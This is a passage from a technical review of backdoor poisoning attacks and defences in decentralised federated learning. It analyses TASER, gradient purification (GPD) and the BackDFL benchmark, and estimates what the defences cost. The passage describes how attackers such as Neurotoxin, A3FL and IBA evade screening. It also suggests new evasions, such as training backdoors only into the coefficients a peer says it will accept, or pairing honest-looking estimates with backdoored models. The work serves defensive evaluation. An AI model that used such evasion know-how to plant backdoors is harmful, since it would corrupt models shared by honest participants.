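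The drone selects the coefficients with the highest scores and sends its neighbours a list of them. Huang and Yang recommend keeping 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Each neighbour replies with its own values for those coefficients only. The drone combines the replies, discards all other coefficients, transforms the result back into a gradient and updates its model.

TASER uses no second derivatives, but its score is related to curvature. Huang and Yang base the first term on Fisher information, an average of squared gradients that approximates the Hessian in a well-trained classifier. The filter therefore tends to keep steep directions, where honest training can undo an attack, and to drop flat ones, where it cannot. This makes it harder for a neighbour to push the model along a flat direction. However, if a backdoor already lies in the dropped directions, the filter may preserve it, because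 the drone's own training no longer changes those directions either.

Huang and Yang tested TASER against two attacks on CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, with 20 per cent of participants malicious. One was PFedBA, which aligns the backdoor's gradient with the ordinary one. The other used unusual examples that honest participants seldom have. TASER kept the ASR below 20 per cent on both datasets. Clean accuracy fell by about 5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on EMNIST.

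TASER also avoided the sudden jumps in ASR that two detection-based defences showed when they misclassified attackers as honest, because it does not classify participants.

The simulation was less decentralised than the method. It picked ten of 200 participants at random in each of 100 rounds, much as a server would, and Huang and Yang describe no graph of neighbours. The results therefore do not show how well TASER works when a backdoor spreads from peer to peer.

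### Do the two tasks use different coefficients?

TASER works only if the backdoor depends on coefficients that the main task doesn't need. Huang and Yang argue that a stealthy attacker has to imitate honest updates at low frequencies and avoid conspicuous changes at high ones, so the backdoor ends up at middle frequencies. They tracked the largest coefficients of 50 clean and 50 malicious participants over 400 rounds. Under a stealthy attack, the malicious participants' largest coefficients were concentrated in particular bands, especially at middle frequencies, whereas they were more scattered under an older, less careful attack.

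This shows that the two groups differ, but the tasks could still share many coefficients. Varying how many coefficients the drones keep tests this more directly. On CIFAR-10 under PFedBA, the backdoor persisted moderately when they kept 30 per cent. At 10 per cent, the ASR was about 15 per cent and clean accuracy was within 5 per cent of the baseline. At 5 per cent, performance deteriorated severely.

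ASR and accuracy both fell as the drones kept fewer coefficients, although ASR fell much faster. The tasks therefore seem to share some coefficients, and the useful range is narrow. If they used entirely separate coefficients, the right filter could remove the backdoor without reducing accuracy.

It is also unclear whether the result depends much on frequency. Huang and Yang do not compare the highest-scoring 10 per cent of coefficients with a random 10 per cent, or with the highest-scoring 10 per cent of ordinary parameters. Any severe cut to the updates might weaken the backdoor before it harms performance on the main task.

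The transform also depends on the order in which the software lists the parameters, which is another reason for doubt. Much of this order is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. For example, the gradient (1, −1, 1, −1) has coefficients (0, 0.77, 0, 1.85), so it is mostly high-frequency. Swapping the second and third parameters changes the gradient to (1, 1, −1, −1) and its coefficients to (0, 1.85, 0, −0.77), which are mostly low-frequency. Some of the order in a real network is meaningful, since the parameters of one neuron usually sit together, but a band that contains the backdoor in one model may not contain it in another.

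Attackers could also exploit TASER itself, because each drone sends all its neighbours, including malicious ones, a list of the coefficients it will accept. A malicious neighbour could train a backdoor that uses only those coefficients, much as Neurotoxin trains one into a chosen subset of parameters. TASER does not limit the size of the values that the neighbour sends back. PFedBA predates TASER and does not adapt to it in this way, so the reported ASRs may be too low.

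### Subtracting a neighbour's past contributions

GPD tries to remove malicious gradients that a peer has already absorbed. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Purification*, build it on gradient tracking, a form of DFL in which each peer keeps an estimate, γ, of the average gradient across the network. Peers exchange these estimates along with their models:

*w_i* ← Σ_*j* *m_ij* (*w_j* − ηγ_*j*)

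γ_*i* ← Σ_*j* *m_ij* γ_*j* + (new local gradient − old local gradient)

As before, *m_ij* is the weight that peer *i* gives to peer *j*. Each estimate builds on earlier ones, so a poisoned contribution can affect updates for many rounds.

A GPD peer therefore keeps a running total of *m_ij*γ_*j* for each neighbour, which is everything that neighbour has contributed to the peer's estimate. If the peer classifies a neighbour as malicious, it drops that neighbour's whole total at once.

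To identify malicious neighbours, the peer compares their estimates with its own. Honest peers' estimates should converge even when their data differ, but their local gradients may not. A neighbour's score is exp(−*D*), where *D* is the distance between the two estimates. The peer rescales the scores to sum to one, then sets each neighbour's next weight to the average of its current weight and rescaled score. It treats a neighbour as malicious once the weight falls below a tenth of its normal value.

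In a fully connected network of ten peers, the normal weight is 0.1 and the cut-off is 0.01. If a neighbour's score is practically zero every round, its weight falls to 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and then 0.00625, so the peer excludes it after four rounds. This delay prevents a brief fault from excluding an honest neighbour.

Suppose a model has one parameter, every honest gradient is 1, and two of the ten peers are attackers who report an estimate of −5 each round. By the time the honest peers exclude them, the attackers have pulled the honest estimates down to about −1. Dropping the attackers' records brings the honest estimates back to about 0.9.

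Li, Miao and colleagues offer a proof that tracking becomes exact again, which would put the estimate back at 1. But the proof assumes that the weights among honest peers summed to one in every past round. They did not, because the attackers held some of the weight until they were excluded.

The score uses absolute distance, so it also depends on the size of the gradients. If the honest estimates nearly coincide, two attackers among ten peers can avoid exclusion by staying within a distance of about 2.5. If all of a peer's neighbours stay more than about 4.5 away, as could happen with uneven data, the peer will exclude them all.

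An excluded attacker may also be able to return, because in the pseudocode the peer multiplies the attacker's record by zero instead of deleting it. If the attacker then sends one honest-looking estimate, its weight can rise above the cut-off again, which restores the old poisoned total.

### What GPD leaves in the model

GPD cleans the gradient estimate but does not correct the parameters. Li, Miao and colleagues chose this because a malicious peer may have real examples of a class that no honest peer has. They expect later honest gradients to preserve what the model learned from those examples and remove the malicious patterns. This is doubtful for a durable backdoor, because even a perfect estimate of the clean gradient would not undo a parameter change in a direction where the clean loss is flat.

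A peer could also multiply the recorded contributions by the learning rate and try to subtract them from its parameters. By then, though, its neighbours would have absorbed some of the damage and sent it back. Sparse networks pose another difficulty, because a peer two links from an attacker receives the poison mixed into an honest neighbour's estimate and cannot use its records to separate the two.

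The threat model also has a gap. Li, Miao and colleagues assume that attackers poison only the gradient estimate, because poisoning the model as well could create inconsistencies that expose them. But GPD's detection step compares only the estimates, so an attacker could send an honest-looking estimate with a backdoored model. Most of the DFL attacks described earlier work by sending backdoored models.

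In the tests, ten fully linked peers, two of them malicious, trained small image classifiers for 50 rounds. Three of the six attacks were untargeted. The other three were targeted and included backdoors, one with a nine-pixel trigger. GPD had the lowest attack success rate of the defences compared in the backdoor tests. Every defence failed when more than 60 per cent of peers were malicious.

Under the nine-pixel attack, GPD's clean accuracy was 94.8 per cent, compared with 90.7 per cent when only honest peers trained the model. This supports the idea that malicious peers can contribute useful knowledge. With no detection step, however, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten classes, so the backdoor would be easy to notice.

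The same test provides rare evidence on curvature methods in DFL. Combined with GPD's detection step, FL-WBC had a clean accuracy of 85.6 per cent and LeadFL 82.9 per cent. However, it was a poor trial of FL-WBC because the noise had a scale of only 0.0001. In several of their own tests, Sun and colleagues used noise that moved parameters by about 0.004 per step, at least 28 times as much. The weaker noise would probably do little to a backdoor. It is also unlikely to explain the lower accuracy, which may instead come from poisoned gradients the model absorbed before detection.

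## What comparative tests show

Most of the evidence comes from researchers testing their own defences, in networks and against attacks that they chose. In August 2026, Bouchiha and colleagues released *BackDFL*, which compares many defences for DFL under the same conditions. It is the broadest comparison yet, and some defences did much worse in it than in the papers that introduced them. However, it covers only screening, so the curvature methods still lack a proper test in DFL.

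### Thirteen screening rules under the same attacks

The default set-up, described earlier, has 20 peers, ten neighbours per peer and three attackers. In the main experiments, the attackers are active from round 30 to round 60. The ASR is that of the worst-affected honest peer.

Five of the 13 defences come from work on DFL: BALANCE, ABALANCE, SCCLIP, UBAR and DFL-Dual. The other eight come from systems with a server, and each peer runs them on the models its neighbours send. M-Krum keeps the models that lie closest to each other, and Trim drops the extreme values of each parameter. Norm-Clip shrinks large updates, and Weak-DP also adds noise. FLAME groups updates by direction, then clips them and adds noise. DeepSight inspects the models, and MMAD combines several measures of distance. The eighth, SPP, failed without a server in the test described earlier.

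That test used Neurotoxin on smartphone movement data. With a server, M-Krum, FLAME and SPP held the ASR to between 16 and 21 per cent, and the backdoor disappeared as soon as the attack ended. In DFL, M-Krum and FLAME blocked the backdoor less effectively and took longer to remove it, especially in larger networks.

In DFL, the attack had an ASR of nearly 100 per cent against Weak-DP and DeepSight, as it did against SPP. But Weak-DP, DeepSight and Norm-Clip had also done badly with a server, with ASRs of up to 84 per cent, so the missing server explains only part of their failure. SPP's failure is the clearest sign that removing the server matters. However, on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, SPP kept the same attack's ASR in DFL between 4 and 43 per cent.

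### Which attacks get through

The main results cover Neurotoxin, A3FL and IBA. Bouchiha and colleagues left out fixed patches, the distributed backdoor attack and simple scaling because these were generally less effective. The table gives the ASR averaged over all 13 defences.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | Traffic signs, IID | Traffic signs, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | 79% | 84% | 35% | 65% |
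| A3FL | 38% | 51% | 28% | 53% |
| Neurotoxin | 23% | 33% | 21% | 38% |

Across both datasets, the mean for IBA was 57 per cent on IID data and 74 per cent on non-IID data. The corresponding means were 33 and 52 per cent for A3FL, and 22 and 35 per cent for Neurotoxin.

IBA beat every defence on CIFAR-10, with attack success rates ranging from 67.7 per cent against DeepSight on IID data to 94.5 per cent against SPP. On IID traffic-sign data, M-Krum, ABALANCE, MMAD, UBAR and DFL-Dual all held IBA's success rate below 10 per cent, and FLAME held it to 10 per cent. When the traffic-sign data were uneven, only ABALANCE (37 per cent), SPP (40 per cent) and UBAR (40 per cent) kept the rate below 50 per cent.

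Bouchiha and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 models separate their classes less clearly, which makes them easier for an optimised trigger to exploit. If so, part of IBA's success may not depend on what peers accept from each other. Dao and colleagues found that IBA's trigger could reach an ASR of 60 per cent on an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model. If the same were true in *BackDFL*, DeepSight's 67.7 per cent would mean that it had blocked most of the poisoning's effect. The results do not include the trigger's ASR on an unpoisoned model, so they cannot show whether it did.

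A result from a system with a server also suggests that a better filter in DFL might not help much against IBA on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues gave M-Krum the expected number of malicious updates in each round, and it detected 82 per cent of IBA's, but the attack still reached an ASR of 100 per cent.

### Which defences hold up

The table below averages the same results by defence. Each average covers 12 tests, which combine three attacks, two datasets, and either IID or non-IID data. The last column shows the number of tests in which the ASR reached 50 per cent, which Bouchiha and colleagues treat as a failure.

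| Defence | Mean ASR, IID | Mean ASR, non-IID | Failures out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABALANCE | 29% | 40% | 2 |
| FLAME | 28% | 44% | 3 |
| UBAR | 30% | 43% | 4 |
| SPP | 33% | 43% | 4 |
| DFL-Dual | 24% | 57% | 4 |
| Trim | 40% | 45% | 4 |
| DeepSight | 40% | 50% | 5 |
| MMAD | 24% | 67% | 6 |
| M-Krum | 24% | 71% | 6 |
| Norm-Clip | 50% | 51% | 6 |
| BALANCE | 46% | 58% | 7 |
| Weak-DP | 56% | 58% | 8 |
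| SCCLIP | 62% | 75% | 10 |

DFL-Dual, M-Krum and MMAD had the lowest ASRs on IID data but performed much worse on non-IID data. All three depend on honest models resembling each other. When honest peers hold different data, their models differ more, while attackers who share a target may send similar models. A rule that keeps the closest models can then increase the attackers' influence. If three of a peer's ten neighbours are malicious, a plain mean gives them 15 per cent of the peer's next model. If the peer accepts only four models, including all three malicious ones, their share rises to 37.5 per cent.

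There is some evidence that this happened. The main results do not include an undefended case, but in a smaller experiment with A3FL on non-IID traffic signs, apparently with the same settings, plain averaging had an ASR of 58 per cent. Six of the 13 defences did worse, including M-Krum at 85 per cent and MMAD and DFL-Dual at 80 per cent. The worst, SCCLIP at 90 per cent, clips models instead of choosing among them, so it must have failed for another reason.

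BALANCE came eleventh in Bouchiha and colleagues' test, although its designers, Fang and colleagues, had reported that it outperformed existing DFL methods. Bouchiha and colleagues' stealthier attacks probably explain much of the difference, but the starting models may also matter. Fang and colleagues started every peer from the same model, whereas Bouchiha and colleagues gave each peer a different one. Two models with independent random parameters are typically about 1.4 times their own length apart, far beyond BALANCE's initial limit of 0.3 times that length.

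ABALANCE came first, but Bouchiha and colleagues designed it themselves, and its lead is less secure than the averages suggest. Against A3FL on non-IID traffic signs, its ASR was 7 per cent with batches of 32 images, the benchmark's default. It was 23 per cent with batches of 48 and 58 per cent with batches of 16, close to the 61 per cent under plain averaging. These differences could be partly chance, since the results do not include the variation between repeated runs. On the movement data, ABALANCE's ASR stayed between 23 and 31 per cent at every batch size.

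Even the leading defences eventually fail as the share of attackers grows. ABALANCE, FLAME and M-Krum still worked on lighter tasks when a quarter of the peers were malicious. When 40 per cent were malicious, the attack success rate at the end of training was 20 per cent on the movement data, but on traffic signs the defences deteriorated sharply once attackers made up more than a third of the network.

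The conclusions in *BackDFL* do not always match its results. Bouchiha and colleagues write that only ABALANCE and UBAR kept IBA's attack success rate (ASR) below 50 per cent on non-IID traffic signs, but SPP did too. They give FLAME's mean ASR as 34 per cent, while their table gives 36. They also conclude that every defence fails against stealthier attacks on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, whatever the communication graph, but nine of the 13 defences kept IBA's ASR below 50 per cent on IID traffic signs, and the main results cover only one graph.

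### Effects of the graph

Bouchiha and colleagues tested six graphs with the movement data and Neurotoxin, which they call a favourable case for defenders. The attack lasted from round 25 to round 50, and they ran each test with three random seeds. Without a defence, the peak ASR ranged from 65.3 per cent on a regular graph of 50 peers with ten neighbours each to 97.8 per cent on a ring. On scale-free, random and small-world graphs, it was about 88 to 95 per cent.

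The ring's high figure seems to contradict the CACTUS results, in which the ring had a much lower ASR than a complete graph. The studies used different attacks and data, but the choice of metric probably matters too. A peer that gives half the weight to its own model gives each neighbour 25 per cent on a ring, but 5 per cent if it has ten neighbours. On a ring, a peer next to an attacker therefore takes in a lot of the backdoor. *BackDFL* scores the worst peer, and peers farther round the ring may be much safer.

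On the ring, SPP removed the backdoor 16 rounds after the attack ended, DeepSight after 22 and Norm-Clip after 24. On the scale-free, random and small-world graphs, and on a regular graph of 20 peers with seven neighbours each, none of the three recovered before training ended. A likely reason is that the backdoor weakens as it travels along a ring, which leaves some fairly clean models to dilute it.

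ABALANCE and UBAR were the only defences to suppress the backdoor on all six graphs. They took at most six rounds and ended with an attack success rate (ASR) of 21 per cent or less. Trim removed the backdoor at once on five graphs but took an average of 36 rounds on the small-world graph, where the ASR ended at 44 per cent. Tests on only the other five graphs might have made Trim look reliable.

Syros and colleagues had judged the trimmed mean ineffective in peer-to-peer training. In their attacks, malicious peers boosted their updates and could choose well-connected positions. The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether the boosting or the positions made the trimmed mean fail.

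### A lower peak can hide a lasting backdoor

Under most defences, IBA reached a lower peak ASR on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but the backdoor lasted more than 40 rounds under nearly all of them. Bouchiha and colleagues warn that the lower peak can mislead readers about robustness. Suppose one defence lets the ASR reach 95 per cent but removes the backdoor within three rounds, while another limits the ASR to 60 per cent but leaves it at 55 per cent for the rest of training. Peers that deploy only their final models would be much safer with the first defence. For peers that use their models throughout training, as cars might, the rounds before the backdoor is removed matter too.

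Under several defences, the A3FL backdoor lasted much longer on FEMNIST than on MNIST, though both datasets contain handwritten characters. On MNIST, nearly every defence ended with an attack success rate (ASR) below 22 per cent and a durability of zero. On FEMNIST, M-Krum, ABALANCE, BALANCE and MMAD also stopped the backdoor immediately, while FLAME, UBAR and DFL-Dual suppressed it only after a long delay. Under clipping and some similarity-based rules, the ASR stayed close to 100 per cent for all 49 recorded rounds.

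The dataset alone may not explain the FEMNIST results, because the peers also trained a different network, for 100 rounds instead of 50 and with ten passes through their data per round instead of one. The experiments on other datasets also change the attack, using IBA for CIFAR-100 and Neurotoxin for the movement data. Together, the experiments show that a defence's success does not carry over from one task to another, but not which feature of the task is responsible.

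Durability also depends on the cut-off. In one test on the movement data, DeepSight ended with an ASR of 33 per cent but still had the maximum durability, so the cut-off there must have been below 50 per cent.

### Why results from different papers cannot be ranked

The tests differ in almost every respect that affects the outcome. Donev's thesis, *Byzantine Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models* (2025), adds another variation: to protect privacy, each peer sends a different third of its model to each of its three neighbours. The table compares Donev's thesis with four of the other studies.

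| Study | Participants | Malicious | Trigger | ASR reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchiha and colleagues | 20 peers, 10 neighbours each | 15% | Fixed or optimised | Worst honest peer |
| Biswas and colleagues | 16 peers, 3 neighbours each | 12.5% | Fixed patch | Average of honest peers |
| Donev | 16 peers, 3 neighbours each | 19% | Fixed patch | End of training |
| Syros and colleagues | 60 peers, several graphs | 5% | Fixed, with boosted updates | Average of all peers |
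| Dao and colleagues | Server, 100 devices, 10 per round | 10% | Fixed or optimised | Global model, last 30 rounds of attack |

How the ASR is summarised across peers (the last column) can by itself reverse a conclusion. If three of 17 honest peers have an ASR of 95 per cent and the other 14 have 10 per cent, the worst case is 95 per cent but the average is 25 per cent. When the ASR is measured can have a similar effect. In one of Dao and colleagues' tests with a server, the ASR averaged 11 per cent over the last 30 rounds of the attack, but it peaked at 100 per cent and stayed above 50 per cent for 97 rounds after the attack stopped.

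Papers also differ in which images they count. Biswas and colleagues exclude images that the model already gets wrong without the trigger, which removes some ordinary mistakes from the score. Donev instead measured the ASR without an attack, which was about 7 to 8 per cent because the model sometimes picks the target class by mistake. In Donev's tests, a version of clipping that adapts its limit to each neighbour's past updates cut the ASR from 85 to 6.7 per cent on IID data, no higher than without an attack. On non-IID data, the ASR with this defence was 17.8 per cent under attack and 8.2 per cent without one, so some of the backdoor remained.

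The attack's schedule can change which of two defences works better. Using a server and a fixed patch on CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues first let attackers take part whenever the server happened to choose them over 300 rounds. Krum, which keeps the single update closest to the others, held the ASR to 5 per cent, while the trimmed mean let it reach 83 per cent. When all the attackers instead sent greatly enlarged updates in a single round, the ASR was 76 per cent with Krum and 1 per cent with the trimmed mean. The enlarged updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum could select one of them.

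A similar reversal occurs within *BackDFL*. In the main results on non-IID traffic signs, A3FL's success rate was 80 per cent against MMAD and 5 per cent against SPP. In a separate test that varied how uneven the data were, with the same dataset, attack and share of attackers, the rate was 3 to 6 per cent against MMAD and 36 to 46 per cent against SPP. A shorter attack could explain MMAD's better result, since Bouchiha and colleagues used a six-round attack in a related test, but it would not easily explain why A3FL did better against SPP.

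Test results also depend on how malicious peers treat incoming models. M-Krum was the strongest defence other than ARGUS in Biswas and colleagues' tests. It held the average ASR to 15 per cent on moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data and to zero on FEMNIST and TinyImageNet. They think this is because the attackers ignored the models they received, so the attackers' own models drifted away from the honest ones and became easy to spot. With no defence, these attackers also cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55 to 43 per cent, which a stealthy backdoor would not do. In *BackDFL*, with equally uneven CIFAR-10 data, M-Krum's worst-peer ASR was 21 per cent against Neurotoxin, but 78 per cent against A3FL and 79 per cent against IBA.

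Attackers can also hide a backdoor in layers that have little effect on the distances a rule measures. In the text experiments by Pan and Tang, the attacker put the backdoor in the first and last layers and imitated honest updates in the middle ones, which hold more than 80 per cent of the parameters, so any distance calculated over the whole model mostly reflects the middle layers. Pan and Tang also found that the attack success rate jumped in image classifiers once the contamination passed a certain level, but rose smoothly in a Transformer, a common type of language model. Near such a jump, a slight difference between two defences could mean an attack success rate close to zero for one and close to 100 per cent for the other.

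Results can be hard to compare even when studies use the same defence with the same settings. Syros and colleagues reduced the ASR to zero with two-limit clipping. Donev copied the limits but measured an ASR of 21 per cent on IID data and 23 per cent on non-IID data. Donev applied the limit to a third of the model at a time. A third of an update's entries typically has 58 per cent of its length, so a limit of 0.1 on each piece is about as strict as a limit of 0.17 on the whole model.

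### The missing test of curvature methods

None of the 13 defences in *BackDFL* corrects for curvature. Bouchiha and colleagues left out defences that change local training, such as BaDFL and LEARN. They also left out methods that repair a trained model, arguing that their assumptions do not hold in DFL. This second exclusion seems too strict for repairs such as FT-SAM, the sharpness-aware fine-tuning described earlier, which needs only a peer's own model and some clean data.

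Biswas and colleagues tested their own implementation of BaDFL. On moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data, it cut the average ASR from 72 to 46 per cent. On TinyImageNet the ASR barely changed, and on FEMNIST it stayed at 99.8 per cent. They point out that BaDFL's designers had tested it only against an untargeted attack, so these results are weak evidence of how well local corrections designed for backdoors work.

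The only published DFL test of FL-WBC and LeadFL appears to be a limited one in the gradient purification study by Li, Miao and colleagues. All peers in that test were linked to each other, so it could not show what happens when a backdoor spreads through honest peers. Nobody seems to have tested either method in DFL on a sparse graph, or against A3FL or IBA.

The case for using them in DFL therefore rests on theory and on experiments with a server. SPP's collapse suggests that success with a server may not carry over to DFL.

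### What a fair test would include

A fair test would compare the curvature methods with ways of getting the same effect with less computation. FL-WBC should be compared with adding noise of the same size to randomly chosen parameters. If that worked equally well, finding the flat directions would add nothing. LeadFL should be compared with a higher learning rate and stronger weight decay, since better training settings alone greatly shortened A3FL's lifespan in a system with a server. The test should also include sharpness-aware training, because its aim conflicts with LeadFL's.

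Each correction should be tested both alone and with a screening rule. *Client self-defense against model poisoning in federated learning*, a thesis on LeadFL, presents the method as an addition to server-side defences, so testing it only by itself would be unfair. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, studied systems with a server and divided defences into screening and repair. Screening works best when malicious updates lie far from honest ones, and repair when they lie close, because the defender can then undo them without damaging the model. An attacker who knows that only one type is in use can choose a distance that defeats it, which is a more general reason to test combinations.

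Fenaux and colleagues tested defences against an attacker who knows the defence, its settings and every honest update before sending its own. The attacker controlled at most four of 20 participants, and sometimes only one, but broke all 13 existing defences they tried. It did not break their three best combinations of screening and repair, in which the server fine-tunes the model on a small set of clean images while limiting the size of each gradient. Some tests used 2,000 clean images, fewer than the 2,500 that a peer with a twentieth of CIFAR-10 would have. Fenaux and colleagues designed both the attack and the defences that withstood it, so other researchers should try to break those defences.

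The attacks should include a fixed patch, Neurotoxin, IBA and a version of A3FL without the coding error that Dao and colleagues found. At least one attacker should know about the correction and adapt to it, for example by adding FL-WBC's noise while training its backdoor. Some attacks should stop early so researchers can measure durability, and others should continue until training ends, as an attack by a malicious neighbour might.

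Researchers should record every honest peer's ASR in every round, so that readers can calculate the average, the worst case and the durability for any cut-off. They should also test each trigger on unattacked models. Each run could be paired with a second run that uses the same batches and random noise, but in which the malicious peers train honestly. The difference between a peer's models in the two runs is that peer's AEP, at least until a screening rule accepts a model in one run and rejects it in the other. If LeadFL works as intended, the AEP should shrink faster than it would without the defence. If FL-WBC lowers the ASR while the AEP stays the same or grows, its noise is damaging the backdoor without removing the attack's effect on the parameters.

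A full test would take 1,440 runs. It would compare six treatments (no correction, FL-WBC, random noise, LeadFL, better settings and sharpness-aware training), each with and without screening, against four attacks on three graphs, with IID and non-IID data and five random placements of the attackers. A first version could take 120 runs by using one sparse graph, non-IID data and only Neurotoxin and IBA. Researchers should choose each method's settings on a different dataset beforehand and compare methods at similar clean accuracy. LeadFL would be worth its extra complexity if it made backdoors fade faster than well-chosen weight decay does, even when the attacker knew that peers were using LeadFL.

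## What the defences cost

A defence uses computing time, memory and network traffic on every honest peer, often in every round, yet most papers report only accuracy and attack success rate. Biswas and colleagues measured the time and traffic of ARGUS, in which peers reconstruct triggers and compare them. For most other methods, resource use can only be estimated. A convenient unit for computing time is the gradient pass, the work of computing one gradient on one batch. Computing only the loss takes about a third as long.

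At 32 bits (four bytes) per parameter, one copy of a network with 11 million parameters takes up 44 MB. The image classifier that Biswas and colleagues trained on TinyImageNet is about this size, since sending it to three neighbours took 135 MB.

### What replaces the full Hessian

The Hessian of a network with *d* parameters has *d*² entries, so the example network's Hessian would take up 484 terabytes. Building it column by column requires 11 million Hessian-vector products. At a fifth of a second each, this would take 25 days, and the matrix would be out of date after the next training step.

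FL-WBC instead compares each training step with the one before. Sun and colleagues say its only overhead is storing two earlier sets of parameters, which would take 88 MB for the example network. The peer also draws a random number for every parameter at each step but computes no extra gradients.

BaDFL uses a similar shortcut, but only once per round. In the version that Biswas and colleagues implemented, a peer takes the change made by its latest local training, subtracts the change between its last two averaged models, divides the result by the learning rate, and treats the quotient as the Hessian's diagonal. This takes very little computation, but the change between averaged models includes whatever the neighbours sent, so the estimate mixes curvature with the neighbours' influence. That may help explain why BaDFL did poorly against backdoors.

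LeadFL needs extra differentiation because the penalty that Zhu, Roos and Chen add to the loss depends on second derivatives. If the extra differentiation takes about as long as a Hessian-vector product, each step takes roughly the time of two to five gradient passes instead of one. Approximating the Hessian with less computation could lower that estimate.

FedSharp uses double backpropagation, which computes a gradient and then differentiates its squared length. This also takes more memory, because the software has to keep the intermediate results of the first calculation for the second. By the same estimate, FedSharp's five training steps require 10 to 25 gradient passes.

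Sharpness-aware training takes two gradient passes per step, so repairing a model with 100 epochs of FT-SAM takes about as much computation as 200 ordinary epochs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Bouchiha and colleagues, each peer trained for 500 epochs in total, so one repair on all of a peer's data would add 40 per cent to its computation.

### Sixty-six models in memory

In FedSharp's test setting, each node keeps the latest model from each of 66 others. For the example network, at 44 MB per model, these would take up about 2.9 GB. Sinha and colleagues used different networks. Their screening thresholds imply sizes of about 90,000 and 117,000 parameters, for which 66 copies would take up about 24 and 31 MB respectively.

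The node stores twice as many models as the largest number of attackers it is meant to withstand, even if nobody attacks. It also computes the loss of up to 66 models on one batch, which takes about as much compute as 22 gradient passes. Screening may therefore take as long as training with the curvature penalty.

FedSharp's nodes also take turns to train. With 100 nodes and 500 rounds, that makes 50,000 turns, which would take nearly six days at ten seconds each. If all the nodes trained at once, the 500 rounds would take less than an hour and a half. The delay comes from the ring design, which the older method Basil also uses, not from the defence itself.

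### Screening more neighbours

Distance checks need the least computation of any form of screening. Measuring the distance between two models takes about three arithmetic operations per parameter. A gradient pass on 32 images typically takes at least 192, equivalent to 64 distance checks.

BALANCE, the rule by Fang and colleagues, also needs little memory. Its threshold depends only on a peer's own model and the round, so the peer can check each model as it arrives, add it to a running total and discard it. ABALANCE needs all the distances before it can set its threshold, so a peer with ten neighbours must hold all ten models (440 MB) or request them again. Bouchiha and colleagues call ABALANCE a low-computation method, which is plausible, but they report no running times. M-Krum computes the distance between every pair of models, which means 45 distances for ten neighbours and 1,225 for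 fifty.

UBAR also computes a loss for each neighbour that passes its distance test. The private probes need several such calculations per neighbour. Pan and Tang limit the total number of calculations by using only a few auditors, but auditors at hubs have the most neighbours to test. DFL-Dual probably needs even more computation, because a peer has to build a synthetic dataset for every neighbour.

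ARGUS lengthened the average round from 21 to 77 seconds on FEMNIST and from 33 to 292 seconds on TinyImageNet. At that rate, the 160 rounds of TinyImageNet training on data-centre graphics processors would take 13 hours instead of an hour and a half. The trigger search accounts for more than 90 per cent of the extra time on TinyImageNet. The number of gradient calculations it needs per round is roughly neighbours × classes × refinement steps. With three neighbours, 200 classes and three steps, that makes 1,800, each on at most one image per class. With ten neighbours it would be 6,000.

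The extra computation does not grow with the size of the whole network or the amount of local data, and it falls as peers evict attackers. The peers in these tests also did little training per round, which makes the relative slowdown look worse. Biswas and colleagues suggest focusing the search on classes already under suspicion, which could cut the largest part of the computation on TinyImageNet up to a hundredfold, but they have not tested this. Exchanging the recovered triggers added less than 0.2 per cent to the traffic.

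### Keeping a history

GPD, the gradient purification method by Li, Miao and colleagues, keeps one running total per neighbour. With ten neighbours, the totals for the example network take up 440 MB, however long training lasts. Sending gradient estimates as well as models doubles the traffic to 88 MB per neighbour in each direction.

PDLRecover needs much more storage because it replays individual rounds. One participant's gradients from 1,000 rounds would take up 44 GB, and the models from those rounds another 44 GB. Participants also hold secret shares of each other's updates. If each share is as large as the original update, shares from ten participants would take up 440 GB. Participants would benefit from this storage only if they discovered an attack.

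The table compares the families for the example network with ten neighbours, except where it gives another number. Entries marked "measured" come from experiments, and the rest are estimates.

| Family | Extra computation | Extra memory | Extra traffic | What peers must choose or know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance checks (BALANCE, ABALANCE) | Under one gradient pass per round | Little for BALANCE, 440 MB for ABALANCE | None | How the threshold tightens |
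| Loss checks (UBAR) | Up to about three gradient passes per round | Up to 440 MB | None | Share of malicious neighbours |
| Trigger search (ARGUS, three neighbours) | Rounds 3.7 to 9 times as long (measured) | Small patches | Under 0.2% (measured) | Similarity cut-off, number of confirmations |
| Noise (FL-WBC) | No extra gradients | 88 MB | None | Noise strength |
| Curvature penalty (LeadFL) | One to four more gradient passes per step | More working memory | None | Penalty strength |
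| Sharpness-aware training | One more gradient pass per step | About 44 MB | None | Size of the uphill step |
| FedSharp (66 stored models) | 27 to 42 more gradient passes per turn | 2.9 GB | Each model goes to 66 nodes | Maximum number of attackers, radio noise |
| Frequency filter (TASER) | Several cosine transforms per round | About 88 MB | About 80% less | Share of coefficients to keep |
| Running totals (GPD) | Under one gradient pass per round | 440 MB | Twice as much | Cut-off for exclusion |
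| Replay (PDLRecover) | One recovery, in about a third less time than retraining (measured) | At least 88 GB per 1,000 rounds | Shares of every update | Who the attackers were |
| Weight decay | Almost none | None | None | Strength of the decay |

When a TASER peer requests 10 per cent of the coefficients, it sends each neighbour a list of about 4.4 MB, and each neighbour returns 4.4 MB of values instead of 44 MB.

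Some of the other training settings that Lachnit and Karame recommend take more computation than weight decay. A higher learning rate adds no computation, but making ten passes through the data per round takes five times as much as making two.

### Choosing settings without seeing the attack

A peer can measure on its own data how much a defence lowers accuracy, but it cannot measure how well the defence removes a backdoor whose trigger it does not know. Researchers can measure both, and some published results depend on settings a real peer could not have chosen. When Biswas and colleagues tested two-limit clipping on FEMNIST, they dropped the unclipped opening phase because they had seen the backdoor spread during it. For M-Krum, they set the number of models to reject to the largest number of attackers among any peer's neighbours.

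Sun and colleagues tried noise strengths from 0.1 to 1 for FL-WBC and compared recovery time with accuracy. A peer that has seen no attack could only pick the strongest noise that keeps its accuracy acceptable, which might be far more or less than it needs. LeadFL's penalty poses the same problem. Settings chosen for one attack may also fail against another, and Biswas and colleagues ran BaDFL with settings published for an untargeted attack.

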